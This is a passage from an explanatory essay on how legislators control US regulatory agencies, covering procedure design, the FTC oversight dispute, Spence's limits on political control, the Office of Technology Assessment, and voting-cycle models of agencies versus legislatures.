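McCubbins and colleagues argue that politicians who pass a law try to prevent the agency from departing from the policy they intended, because a departure is so hard to correct. Specifying exactly what the agency must do doesn't work when the right policy depends on facts that nobody has yet, as it does with most chemicals. But the politicians can still decide who will have influence over the agency once those facts are known.

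Procedures help politicians control an agency partly by shaping where it gets its information. An agency with a small staff, no research money and a demanding court to satisfy has to rely on what well-organized companies tell it. It relies on them less if it has its own scientists and money to help poorer groups take part. Procedures also slow the agency down and make it announce its plans, so the law's supporters can object before the policy changes. In this theory, politicians want some of the delay that reformers have long treated as a defect of rulemaking.

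Assigning the burden of proof is perhaps politicians' strongest device for controlling agencies. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, a company could sell a new chemical unless the EPA proved it was hazardous. Whoever has to prove the case tends to lose when the evidence is thin, so Congress had favoured chemical makers without ever voting on a particular chemical. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that, apart from chemicals posing an imminent risk, the EPA had not managed to regulate any of the 50,000 under its jurisdiction, while few new drugs came to market in the United States compared with other countries.

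The comparison is suggestive, but drugs and industrial chemicals differ in many ways besides the burden of proof. For example, there are far fewer new drugs, and a company with a patent on one has good reason to pay for trials.

McCubbins and colleagues expect a well-designed procedure to run on "autopilot". If the groups it favours change their minds, the agency's decisions change too, without a new law from Congress. Autopilot also lets a coalition keep its influence long after voters have replaced it.

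Feinstein recounts an objection by the law professor Glen Robinson to the idea that Congress uses procedure to favour particular groups. Robinson looked at the statutes of a range of agencies and found little that specified their internal structure. If the idea were right, Congress should have varied procedure more from agency to agency. The contrast between drugs and chemicals shows that Congress sometimes does vary it, but a few examples cannot show that it does so routinely or intentionally.

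### What tighter procedures cost

Congress cannot be sure what effect a procedure will have. When it set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it required the commission to contract with outsiders to write safety rules but gave it too little money to cover the cost. Only consumer organizations and testing bodies sponsored by manufacturers were willing to pay the difference and take part. In 1981 Congress changed the process to give trade associations a chance to write voluntary standards, which kept the consumer organizations from controlling the agenda. If this was deck-stacking, as McCubbins presents it, Congress needed two attempts.

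In 1995, the political scientist Kathleen Bawn built this kind of doubt into a theory of procedure. According to Wikisum's summary, she argues that procedures determine whose signals reach an agency and so influence, imprecisely, which policy the agency prefers. A legislature can tighten the procedures to be more certain of what the agency will do. But a less independent agency can apply less of its technical knowledge, so the legislature becomes less certain that the policy will work.

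In the basic model, choosing between loose and tight procedures resembles choosing between a distant agency that sees the whole shock and a close one that misses part of it, except that here the legislature creates the difference. Suppose loose procedures leave the agency's ideal point at either −2 or 2, with a loss of 4 in either case, while tight procedures fix it at the legislature's ideal point of 0 but stop the agency from acting on some of the evidence. Tight procedures are better if the uncorrected part of the shock has a variance of 2, but worse if the variance is 6.

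A legislature should therefore give an agency more freedom when the technical questions are hard, even if it trusts that agency no more than others. The example treats the agency's knowledge as fixed, but Stephenson argues that procedures can also change how much effort an agency puts into learning.

### The dispute over the Federal Trade Commission

The most famous argument about whether these controls work concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In the 1970s the FTC sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising to children. By 1979 it had become the standard example of an agency out of control. Senators denounced it at hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of its projects.

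Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, argued that the FTC had been doing what Congress wanted. Congress rarely held hearings on the agency and did not examine it closely when it did, which was usually taken as evidence of the agency's independence. But hearings will also be rare if officials know what will get them punished and avoid it. On this reading, Congress successfully controlled the FTC in the years before 1979.

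Weingast and Moran argued that the Senate subcommittee in charge of consumer affairs had changed. After the 1976 election it shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured its members' views with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to legislators. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many activist cases under way, so it came into conflict with its new overseers.

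Weingast and Moran also studied the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an old law that protected small businesses. This is better evidence than the rarity of hearings, because it links what the agency did to what its overseers wanted. But the data stop in 1976, just before the turnover that is supposed to explain the clash, so the estimates only predict how the FTC would respond to the new subcommittee.

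Critics explained the same record differently in letters to *Regulation*, the magazine that had published the article. The letters appear in *Politics and Economic Inefficiency* (1982). One critic, Paul Chassy, wrote that the subcommittee's new chairman had a low liberal rating but a good record on consumer protection. He attributed the fall in small-business cases to a change of chairman at the FTC, and the fall in consumer cases to a switch from suing individual companies to writing general rules.

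Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the FTC, agreed that Congress had supervised the agency only lightly for most of the 1970s, but thought this was because Congress liked what the agency was doing. He also complained that the study ignored the House, and that business lobbying and public opinion had shifted at the same time as the subcommittee. Weingast and Moran replied that lawyers and economists inside the FTC might well shape its choices, but said this could not explain why the mix of cases followed the subcommittee from year to year.

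Moe's main criticism of Weingast and Moran was that they had left out the president. For years the FTC had mostly been a source of jobs for politicians' allies. After critical reports in 1969, President Nixon appointed two chairmen who cleared out much of the old staff and turned the FTC into an activist agency. Congress went along, though some members resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. If Moe is right, the FTC could have followed the president's lead while the Senate subcommittee merely approved. Moe also argued that the statistical results were spurious.

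### What could separate the two readings

Congress may hold few hearings because it has given up on oversight, because its agencies obey out of fear and there is little to find, or, in Katzmann's explanation, because the agency and its overseers agree. The number of hearings alone does not show which of these is true.

Delegating to an agency can increase the number of legislative hearings, so more hearings may be a sign that delegation is working. Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2005), in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, describe a lobby group that can take a request either to an agency or to the legislature. In their example, the group takes small matters to the agency and large ones to the legislature. The legislature can therefore infer that anything it hears about is important enough for a hearing, and holds one 20 per cent of the time. Without the agency, the group would bring every matter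 to the legislature, which would hold no hearings because the average matter would not justify one.

Researchers disagree about how often Congress oversees agencies. *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald, 2023) found that one important House committee has paid much less attention to officials' activities since the late 1980s. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) counted a wider range of activities as oversight and concluded that Congress oversees agencies much more often than scholars had thought.

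If Congress controls agencies by threat, they should change their behaviour after a hearing. Feinstein tested this with 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, which were criticisms of agencies in inspectors' reports, government auditors' lists and newspaper editorials. Infractions that led to a hearing within a year were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. About 239 of the 656 infractions in an average year persisted into the next, and Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so.

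This is fairly good evidence that hearings matter, and it counts against the bleakest view of Congress. But it probably overstates the effect of hearings. Feinstein's theory is that committees prefer to hold them when they expect the agency to give in, so some of these problems might have gone away without one. The data also include only errors that an inspector, an auditor or a journalist had already noticed, which would leave out a bad estimate buried in a risk assessment.

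To show control by threat without relying on hearings, a researcher would need a case in which the overseers' aims changed without a new president or a shift in public opinion, and the agency's decisions then changed too. The FTC's history contains no such case. Studies that compare groups, agencies or districts can come somewhat closer to isolating the effect of threats.

### Medicare fees and federal grants

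In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) tested whether public comments make an agency favour the groups a law was meant to help. The case was a reform of how Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. Congress wanted to raise fees for primary care relative to surgery and other procedures. If the comment process works as McCubbins and colleagues claim, the agency running Medicare should have been more responsive to the doctors Congress meant to help. Balla found that it was more responsive to doctors who expected fee cuts.

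This result counts directly against the theory, though only in one programme. Balla does not conclude that Congress had little influence, since it could have used other means. The result also fits the logic of fire alarms quite well, because doctors about to lose income are the most likely to call their representative, and an agency that wants to avoid trouble has reason to placate them. The two halves of the theory can therefore predict opposite outcomes.

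Berry and Gersen (2017), in *Agency Design and Political Control*, used a much larger sample and found more support for the idea that design matters. They asked whether agencies with more political appointees among their senior managers are more responsive to politicians. Regulations are hard to compare across agencies, so they studied spending. Their data cover about $25 trillion of non-defence spending between 1984 and 2007, broken down by agency, congressional district and year, which gives nearly 200,000 observations.

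An agency may favour one party's districts for nonpolitical reasons. The housing department, for example, spends heavily in cities, and cities elect Democrats. Berry and Gersen therefore compared the money each district received from an agency before and after its representative joined or left the president's party. The funding gain from moving into the president's party was about 6.7 percentage points larger when the share of appointees among an agency's top managers was 22 percentage points higher. There was no significant gain at the agencies with the fewest appointees.

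The type of appointee mattered too. Agencies with more Senate-confirmed managers were more responsive to the majority party in the House, while those with more managers chosen by the president alone were more responsive to the president's party. It is hard to think of a coincidence that would produce both patterns, which strengthens the case that appointments are the cause, although presidents do not place appointees at random. Other features of agency design, such as whether the agency was created under divided government, made little difference.

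Responsiveness here means that districts got more money when their representatives had the right political connections. Few voters would ask for this kind of control. Berry and Gersen also caution that rulemaking may work differently, and their method is of little use for studying agencies that award few grants, such as the Food and Drug Administration. Legislators need no expertise to see whether a grant has reached their district, but it is much harder for them to judge whether an exposure limit is set at the right level.

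## Spence's argument that politicians cannot control technical choices

David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas, began a long argument about the limits of political control with two articles in 1997, *Agency Policy Making and Political Control* and *Administrative Law and Agency Policy-Making*. In 2002 he cited the first for the complaint that researchers who test whether politicians control agencies often count inspections or enforcement actions, because these are much easier to quantify than the content of a decision. The EPA could inspect more factories after a hearing without changing its exposure limits.

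The case against political control has three premises, which Spence develops in later articles. The premises are that politicians cannot foresee the choices an agency will face, do not understand many of those choices when the agency makes them, and lack the time, agreement or motive to act on what they do understand. Without foresight, politicians will struggle to write good instructions in advance. Control after the fact fails if they either do not understand a choice or do not act on it.

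### Choices that nobody foresaw

The premise that nobody can write a rule in advance that will work well in every situation it covers is the easiest to accept. Spence (2022) treats it as well established in *Naïve Administrative Law*. Wilkinson adds in *Assessing the Administrative State* that technical knowledge grows daily and the legislative process cannot keep up.

The Federal Power Act of 1935, for example, required wholesale electricity prices to be "just and reasonable", and for decades regulators applied this by controlling prices closely. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees the wholesale market, later used the same words to move the industry to competition. Utilities had to sell power plants, and companies that sold wholesale power faced new risks. Congress helped in 1992 by letting regulators require the owners of power lines to carry other companies'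 electricity, but nobody in the Congress of 1935 had planned any of this.

However, Congress can prepare for surprises without predicting them. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA regulate pollutants that nobody had identified when the law passed. It ties some limits to the "best available control technology", so they tighten as equipment improves. It requires the EPA to consider cost in some decisions and ignore it in others. Spence presents these provisions as sensible delegation, but they are also a form of control, because Congress decided how officials should treat cost before anyone knew which pollutants they would regulate.

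Spence thinks Congress should decide what to achieve and leave agencies to decide how, but that division is hard to maintain. Spence's "how" questions about cleaning up the electricity supply include whose neighbourhoods will get the new infrastructure and whether taxpayers or electricity customers will pay for it. Engineers have no special claim to answer either question. If Congress delegates everything it failed to foresee, it will hand over some of these decisions along with the technical ones.

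### Thirty years of dam licences

Politicians might not need foresight if they can shape the agency that will make the choices. Spence (1999), in *Managing Delegation Ex Ante*, tested this idea on two sets of decisions made from 1960 to 1990 in the federal programme that licenses hydroelectric dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has run the programme since 1977, when it replaced the Federal Power Commission.

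A company needs regulators' approval to run a hydroelectric plant. Grandy and Hiatt note that approval often takes years and that state agencies can add their own restrictions. Much of the conflict is over the river, because water released to help fish may generate less electricity, and fish ladders, which let fish swim past the dam, cost money.

Spence found that some tools of ex ante control, but not all, noticeably changed the content of FERC's decisions. This is stronger evidence of influence than a rise in inspections would be, because it concerns what the agency decided. It also rules out the most sweeping version of the argument, that politicians have no effect on technical choices.

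Among changes to the agency's structure, those meant to influence its preferences had the largest and most lasting effects. This makes sense if politicians' main obstacle is a lack of foresight. In the basic model, moving an agency's ideal point from 2 to 1 cuts the principal's loss from 4 to 1, whatever the shock. Politicians who change an agency's preferences do not have to guess which dams it will license. The finding also agrees with *Agency Design and Political Control*, in which agencies with more political appointees steered more money to politicians' allies, although grants and dam licences are very different.

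Procedures worked better when they burdened particular decisions than when they burdened every decision. Suppose an agency values a licence without a fish ladder at 10 and a licence with one at 8. If both licences require paperwork that lowers their value to the agency by 3, the values become 7 and 5, and the agency still leaves out the ladder. If only the licence without a ladder requires the paperwork, the values are 7 and 8, and the agency includes the ladder.

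Some procedures in American law add work for an agency whatever it decides, while others add work only for certain decisions. Since 1970, agencies have had to study the environmental impact of major projects, whatever conditions they impose. Under a 1986 law, FERC must also publish its reasons when it rejects protections that wildlife agencies recommend, so rejecting them takes more work than accepting them.

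Finally, Spence found that FERC seems to have resisted political control, sometimes successfully. This resistance suggests that the agency and the politicians wanted different things, which studies of delegation often assume without checking. It also means that these tools had less effect than their designers wanted.

Together, the findings support the claim that politicians could push FERC in a direction but could not rely on getting the result they wanted. This is weaker than the claim in this section's heading. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, a later study of nearly 500 licences issued between 1983 and 2005, goes further against the argument. It found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences on FERC's decisions.

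Both studies are limited as tests of foresight. American attitudes to rivers and wildlife changed greatly between 1960 and 1990, and the views of FERC's officials could have changed with them. Dams are also an old technology, so Congress knew that there would be more of them and that they would harm fish, even though it could not know which river the next application would concern. Legislators can foresee much less when an agency regulates something new.

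### Judging a decision once it is made

Spence's argument about politicians' understanding is strongest where experts disagree. Some models of a clean electricity supply rely entirely on renewable power and storage. Others keep some plants that can run in any weather, because replacing the last 15 or 20 per cent of fossil power with renewables requires a lot of spare equipment that would rarely run. Spence cites one estimate of about $35,000 per household for an all-renewable supply. Other analysts put the extra cost much lower, because much of the money would replace spending on dirtier plants. To choose between these estimates, a legislator would have to judge what utilities would otherwise have built and how fast the price of batteries will fall.

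The usual remedy is to ask agencies to explain themselves. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which the expertise that makes agencies necessary also makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and openness. In Caputo's account, these requirements kept government lawful, but they accumulated until they made it less effective and harder to understand.

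The best objection to this premise is that politicians can make good decisions without understanding the evidence. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in 1994 that politicians can sometimes get from an agency the policies they would have chosen themselves after studying the subject. To do so, they have to learn from someone who knows the subject and has a reason to be truthful. That person may want the same outcome as the politicians, or other people may be able to check the person's claims and punish a lie.

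A small example shows how valuable a good informant can be. A legislature with an ideal point of 0 must accept an agency's new rule or keep the old one, whose outcome of −3 is too lax. The new rule's outcome is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the legislature can't tell which. If its loss is the squared distance from its ideal point, it loses 9 by keeping the old rule and 20 on average by accepting the new one, so it keeps the old one.

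Suppose a trade union understands the rule and also has an ideal point of 0. It will support the new rule if the outcome would be 2 and oppose it if the outcome would be 6. By following the union, the legislature cuts its average loss to 6.5, the same as it would get from this choice if it understood the rule itself.

The union does not need to share the legislature's aims exactly, because any informant with an ideal point between −0.5 and 1.5 would give the same advice. An industry group that likes the old rule would oppose the new one in both cases, and an environmental group with an ideal point of 4 would support it in both cases, so the legislature would learn nothing from their views.

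There is some evidence that people use shortcuts like this. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures to reform insurance. Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. Legislators have staff and regular dealings with lobbyists, so they ought to be able to use such shortcuts at least as well.

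But the union's advice only helps the legislature choose between two existing options. If the legislature had all the facts and could write its own rule, it would choose an outcome of 0 and lose nothing. Cues are therefore much better for deciding whether to stop an agency than for deciding what it should do instead.

They also depend on an informed outsider whose aims are close enough to the politicians' own. Chemical companies, a union and public health bodies all had people who could understand the EPA's analysis of asbestos. For an obscure solvent that only one company makes, that company may be the only outsider with useful knowledge. On the whole, Lupia and McCubbins have a good reply to Spence for disputes that attract several well-informed groups, but his argument is stronger for other disputes.

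Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, complicates the premise in a different way. In Tai's model, an outsider has the information, and political leaders could get some of it directly. But the outsider may produce better information for the agency because of the agency's own policy preferences. For instance, a company might give a friendly senator a thin study but pay for a careful one if it has to persuade a sceptical toxicologist at the EPA.

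Politicians in this model may therefore gain from having an agency between them and the company, even if they know less as a result. If Tai is right, some of the ignorance Spence describes is part of a sensible arrangement. The model does not show how common such arrangements are.

### Experts on the legislature's payroll

The obvious reply to the claim that legislatures cannot understand technical choices is that they can hire their own experts if they don't trust lobbyists. The US Congress tried this in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. The OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office's reports usually compared policy options without recommending one, which helped it work for both parties.

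OTA produced about 750 reports. In 1983 it found limited scientific evidence for the accuracy of lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them on staff. The report was probably not the only reason for the ban, but Congress had technical advice and acted in line with it.

Another report, published in September 1995, the month OTA closed, compared the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's forecasts for several workplace rules with what happened afterwards. In many cases, companies had complied for much less than the agency predicted. Lobbyists were unlikely to tell Congress about this mistake, because an industry has little reason to complain that regulators overestimated its costs. Only a legislature with its own analysts is likely to find this kind of error.

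By then OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Critics also complained that OTA's studies took too long and overlapped with other bodies' work. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it. In the year the funding stopped, the House also cut its committee staff by about a third.

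OTA's closure fits poorly with a simple version of Spence's argument. Congress gave up a way to understand more in order to save a small amount of money, which looks more like a lack of motive than an inability to understand. But OTA averaged about 35 reports a year, while agencies issue thousands of rules. Even a much larger office could have followed only a small share of agencies' technical choices.

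No single body replaced OTA. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, employs some scientists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to more than a hundred people. Also in 2019, the House proposed $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

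This capacity is vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget at about $812 million for the year ending in September 2026. Most of that money pays for audits and other work that has little to do with science.

Advisers are agents too, and a legislature has to decide how far to trust them. adambrown.info's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, notes on a book by two political scientists, summarizes the pessimistic view that Congress often makes its problem worse by creating one agent to watch another. Its example is the GAO, which duplicated auditing work the Treasury was already doing. OTA's evenly divided board was one answer to this worry, since neither party could easily use the office against the other, but it did not save OTA when one party decided it could do without the office.

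The UK Parliament has its own small office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which began in 1989 with outside donations and became permanent in 2001. POST produces short briefings, many written by visiting doctoral students, rather than the long studies that OTA did. Committees of MPs can also appoint specialist advisers. But better advice makes less difference in Parliament because it rarely votes against the government. The government normally has a majority, so MPs who understand a regulation and dislike it may still be unable to stop it.

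### Time, agreement and motive

Spence writes that Congress has neither the time nor the inclination to develop an agency's expertise, and that members who agree about a goal often disagree about how to reach it. This disagreement would matter even if every member had the agency's expertise.

In 2002 Spence used a standard example from voting theory to show how such disagreement can stop a legislature from settling on anything. The example can be applied to three ways of cutting emissions. A third of legislators prefer a tax to a mandate and a mandate to a subsidy. Another third prefer the mandate, then the subsidy, then the tax. The rest prefer the subsidy, then the tax, then the mandate. Two-thirds will then vote for the tax over the mandate, two-thirds for the mandate over the subsidy, and two-thirds for the subsidy over the tax. Whichever option the legislature picks, a majority will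 prefer one of the others.

When there is no policy that the legislature as a whole wants, it is unclear what bureaucratic drift would mean. Spence argues similarly that, under gridlock, a Congress that cannot assemble a majority on an issue has no will on that issue for an agency to defy. This argument is correct but incomplete, because a divided legislature can still agree that some outcomes are unacceptable, and an agency that chose one of them would be defying it.

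Disagreement between the parties makes it even harder for Congress to act. On a two-point scale of legislators' views about regulating markets, the gap between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican in the House grew from less than 0.6 in the 1970s to 0.86 by early 2022. Spence argues that Congress passes major regulatory laws only when one party controls the government with large majorities or when the parties don't disagree much about regulation. Congress passed the laws that built most of the US regulatory system in three periods that met these conditions, the last of which ended in 1990. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) describe how agencies make policy when Congress does not, for example by applying the Clean Air Act to climate change.

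Congress has acted more often since 1990 than this account might suggest. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, although that case fits Spence's condition of one-party control with large majorities. A better counterexample is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress overhauled in 2016 with bipartisan support and a House vote of 403 to 12. The new version took cost out of the EPA's judgement of risk, removing one of the obstacles that had defeated the first asbestos ban. Congress did understand and correct the problem, but only 25 years after the court's 1991 decision, and until then the EPA had little prospect of banning asbestos under the old law.

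Climate policy has gone much as Spence predicted. In 2022 Spence expected that any climate law would pass very narrowly, with little or no Republican support, and would not last. That August, Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes, and the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate. A Republican Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

Legislators also need a reason to care. In Spence's account, a vote is risky for a legislator if voters care about the issue and are likely to notice the vote, and the seat is not safe. Otherwise, the legislator can follow the voters' wishes anyway, please an interest group, or trade the vote for support on something else. Few voters will learn how their representative voted on asbestos in eight chlorine plants. A member with one of those plants in the district has good reason to study the subject, but most others can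 ignore it.

Moe, the critic of the FTC study, reached a similar conclusion. According to Wikisum, he argued that rational members of Congress worry about oversight only when it affects their chances of re-election. An agency may therefore move away from what Congress wants without provoking a response, even if members notice.

Defenders of political control reply that Congress may not need to act if agencies expect punishment and behave accordingly. In the earlier example, suppose the agency's ideal point is 6 and it can make the new rule as strict as it likes. The agency stops at 3 because it knows the legislature will restore the old rule, at −3, if the union reports that the new one is worse. The legislature has therefore changed the policy without holding a hearing or reading any evidence.

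But at 3 the legislature loses 9, the same as under the old rule. The threat keeps the agency from making the legislature worse off, but all the benefit of the new rule goes to the agency. And if the legislature can't agree to restore the old rule, the agency can go to 6. The argument that agencies obey out of fear is therefore a good reply to the claim that Congress rarely acts, but not to the claim that it can't act.

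American law makes some threats to overrule agencies more believable than others. Since 1996, Congress has been able to cancel a new rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. It has used this power mostly in the months after a new president took office, because presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. A new Congress can reach back only to rules from roughly the last few months of the previous one, so agencies hurry to finish important rules before an election. The EPA published its asbestos ban in March 2024, early enough that the Congress that took office in January 2025 could not cancel it this way.

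## Whether voters do better with agencies than with legislators

Weak political control over agencies does not necessarily hurt voters. Legislators are agents too, chosen by voters to decide on their behalf, and they can also stray from what voters want. When they do, an agency that drifts away from Congress may be moving closer to the public.

In *A Public Choice Case for the Administrative State*, Cross and Spence (2000) used public choice, the economic study of politics, to ask whether agencies or legislatures serve voters better. Their standard is the policy that the median voter would choose if fully informed. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ranked from those who want the laxest policy to those who want the strictest. That voter's favourite policy beats any other in a straight vote because a majority is closer to it. Cross and Spence specify full information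 because most people have no reason to study asbestos or acid rain.

De Figueiredo and Stiglitz distinguish what informed voters would choose from what Congress would have enacted with the agency's time and expertise. Bureaucratic drift usually means departing from what Congress would have wanted, so an agency can drift a long way and still do what informed voters would choose.

Cross and Spence give two reasons why an agency may come closer than a legislature to the views of the informed median voter. The first is that its officials know more, and what people know affects what they want. For example, they suggest that conservatives may start out more favourable to free trade, but that liberals and conservatives alike may support it more as they learn economics. On questions like this, officials who have studied the evidence should disagree less than legislators do, and their views should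 be closer to what voters would think after studying it.

The second reason is that officials do not face elections. This is more surprising, because elections are supposed to keep legislators close to the voters. In 2002, Spence used two models to show how an elected legislature can still choose policies away from the centre of voter opinion.

### One safe seat in a legislature of seven

The first model has three Democrats and four Republicans, and each member has the same ideal point as the median voter in their district. Suppose these ideal points are at positions 1 to 7 on a line from strict regulation to lax, with the Democrats at 1, 2 and 3. If every member fears the voters and anyone can propose an amendment, the legislature chooses position 4, because members 1 to 4 will vote for it over anything laxer and members 4 to 7 will vote for it over anything stricter.

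Now suppose member 1 has a safe seat, and a conservative interest group that wants a policy of 6 offers campaign money. If member 1 votes as the group wishes, the seven members vote as if their positions were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The middle position moves from 4 to 5, so one member has shifted the law away from what that member's own constituents want. Member 1 could have the same effect without corruption by trading the vote to member 6 for help with a bill that those constituents care about more.

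The outcome changes only when a member crosses the middle. If member 5 votes like member 7, the legislature still chooses 4. If a liberal group wins over member 7 while a conservative group wins over member 1, the two changes cancel out. The model is therefore a better guide to issues where the pressure is lopsided, such as when a few companies face large costs and the people who would benefit are scattered and inattentive.

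Whoever decides what comes to a vote can also change the outcome, even if every member fears the voters. Suppose the existing policy is at 7 and the legislature may vote on only one alternative. Republican leaders can propose 5.5, the middle of their own party, and everyone except member 7 will support it. If members 1 and 2 control the agenda instead, they can propose 2, which passes four to three because member 4 is 2 away from it and 3 away from the existing policy.

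### The acid-rain law that two-thirds oppose

Spence's second model is a hypothetical law on acid rain, set in the debate over the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, and one way to reduce it is to switch to coal that contains less sulphur. The legislature has to decide how large the cuts should be and whether plants may freely switch fuel. Its members belong to three groups of equal size:

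| Group | Emission cuts | Choice of fuel | Cares more about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Small | Free | Emission cuts |
| Liberals | Large | Free | Emission cuts |
| Eastern coal representatives | Large | Switching discouraged | Choice of fuel |

Two-thirds of the members want large cuts and two-thirds want free choice of fuel, so both would pass if members voted on each issue separately and according to their preferences. But the coal representatives can offer to vote for small cuts if the conservatives vote to discourage switching fuels. Each group gives up the issue it cares about less to win the one it cares about more. Small cuts and a provision discouraging switching then both pass with two-thirds of the vote.

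This result is unstable. If members vote on whole packages without trading, and each group judges a package first by the issue it cares about more, no package beats all the others. Small cuts with switching discouraged beat large cuts with free choice, because conservatives and coal representatives each get what matters most to them. But small cuts with free choice beat small cuts with switching discouraged, with the votes of conservatives and liberals. Large cuts with free choice then beat small cuts with free choice, with the votes of liberals and coal representatives, which completes a cycle. The remaining package, large cuts with switching discouraged, also loses to large cuts with free choice.

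Leaders who control the order of votes can therefore choose which proposal wins. If they start with a proposal that makes small cuts and discourages switching fuels, one majority will vote for larger cuts, and another will then vote to allow a free choice of fuel. Leaders who prefer that result can end the voting at that point.

Spence also considers letting the legislature set the cuts and an agency choose the fuel. But even large cuts with the fuel decision left to the agency lose to large cuts with free choice of fuel. The model explains why legislators might want to escape the cycle, but not how they would agree to do so.

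A defender of vote trading would say that it rightly gives more weight to people who care strongly about an issue. Spence replies that a trade can benefit a few at the expense of many, as when three members of the House each obtain an unnecessary military base and the other 432 are slightly worse off.

In the acid-rain example, suppose each group gains s from winning the issue it cares about more and w from winning the other. Large cuts with free choice give the three groups s + 3w in total, while the traded law gives them 2s. The conservatives and coal representatives gain from the trade whenever s is greater than w, but the total rises only if s is more than three times w. If s is 2 and w is 1, they will make the trade even though it reduces the total from 5 to 4. Vote trading can therefore benefit the public as a whole, but legislators will also make trades that do not.

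Spence's law is a hypothetical he considers plausible, and he notes that political scientists disagree about how often such distortions happen. The history of acid rain regulation gives his argument mixed support. In 1971 the EPA let new coal plants meet its standard by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur regardless of which coal they burned, which protected eastern mines. This fits Spence's guess that the EPA would be less likely than Congress to produce the unpopular package. But in 1990 Congress required large cuts and let plants switch fuel, which is what two-thirds of Spence's hypothetical legislature wanted.

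Congress has sometimes restrained itself. In 1988, and several times since, it let an independent commission draw up the list of military bases to close, so that members could not trade votes to save bases in their own districts or states. Spence interprets such laws as Congress asking to be stopped from trading votes again.

### Why an agency might stay nearer the centre

Spence argues that agencies avoid the endless cycle in the acid-rain example because a single head can decide. A commission with several members could still cycle, but statutes and courts often force it to decide. The range of likely policies is also narrower, because people who join an agency tend to believe in its mission and so disagree less than legislators do, and because courts keep them within the statute. Officials also have less to trade. An EPA official has no vote on farm subsidies to exchange for support on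 sulphur, and has no re-election campaign for companies to fund.

An agency's hierarchy explains why it reaches a decision, but gives no reason to expect one near the middle of the range of views. A head who favoured small cuts with switching discouraged could impose that policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Spence accepts that agencies avoid the problem only by breaking some of these conditions, including the one that no single person should dictate the result. But Spence claims that minorities find it harder to exploit an agency's violations than a legislature's.

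A narrow range of views within an agency helps voters only if those views are close to what voters want. Suppose the informed median voter is at 4 on a policy scale, and the legislature is equally likely to end up at 2 or 6. If the voter's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and 4, the loss is 4 either way. An agency that always chooses 5 reduces the loss to 1, but one that always chooses 7 raises it to 9, even though it is just as predictable.

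Spence expects agency missions to start out close to the centre because Congress tends to pass major regulatory laws when the public is paying attention and ignoring it is riskiest for legislators. Spence acknowledges the harder problem that voters' views change while a mission makes officials slow to follow, but replies that an agency's opponents can publicize what it is doing. Because publicity informs voters, it should work best when the agency has departed from what informed voters want.

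In the early 1980s, for example, Democrats in Congress publicized the relaxed enforcement of hazardous-waste laws under Anne Burford, President Reagan's first head of the EPA. Within two years Burford had resigned and the administration had largely given up trying to relax enforcement. This case is weak evidence for leaving agencies alone, because a president's appointee caused the problem and elected legislators helped to correct it. In the dam-licensing programme, critics of the agency needed decades to achieve gradual change.

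De Figueiredo and Stiglitz give reasons to doubt that agencies are as sheltered from interest groups as Spence suggests. Spence relies partly on the requirement that agencies keep most of their contacts with such groups on the record. But de Figueiredo and Stiglitz report that agencies often settle the content of a rule in private meetings before they publish a proposal, and that the groups at those meetings are unlikely to represent the median voter. When agencies disclose private meetings held after the proposal, they usually reveal little more than the topic.

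Spence also argues that agency officials, as the president does, serve the whole nation instead of a single district. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz are sceptical of this argument even for presidents, who need only a winning coalition in the Electoral College. Voters must also accept or reject a candidate's whole programme, so a president can take unpopular positions on many regulatory questions and still win. Stephenson has argued that moderate insulation from the president can bring an agency closer to the median voter.

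### When politicians choose who decides

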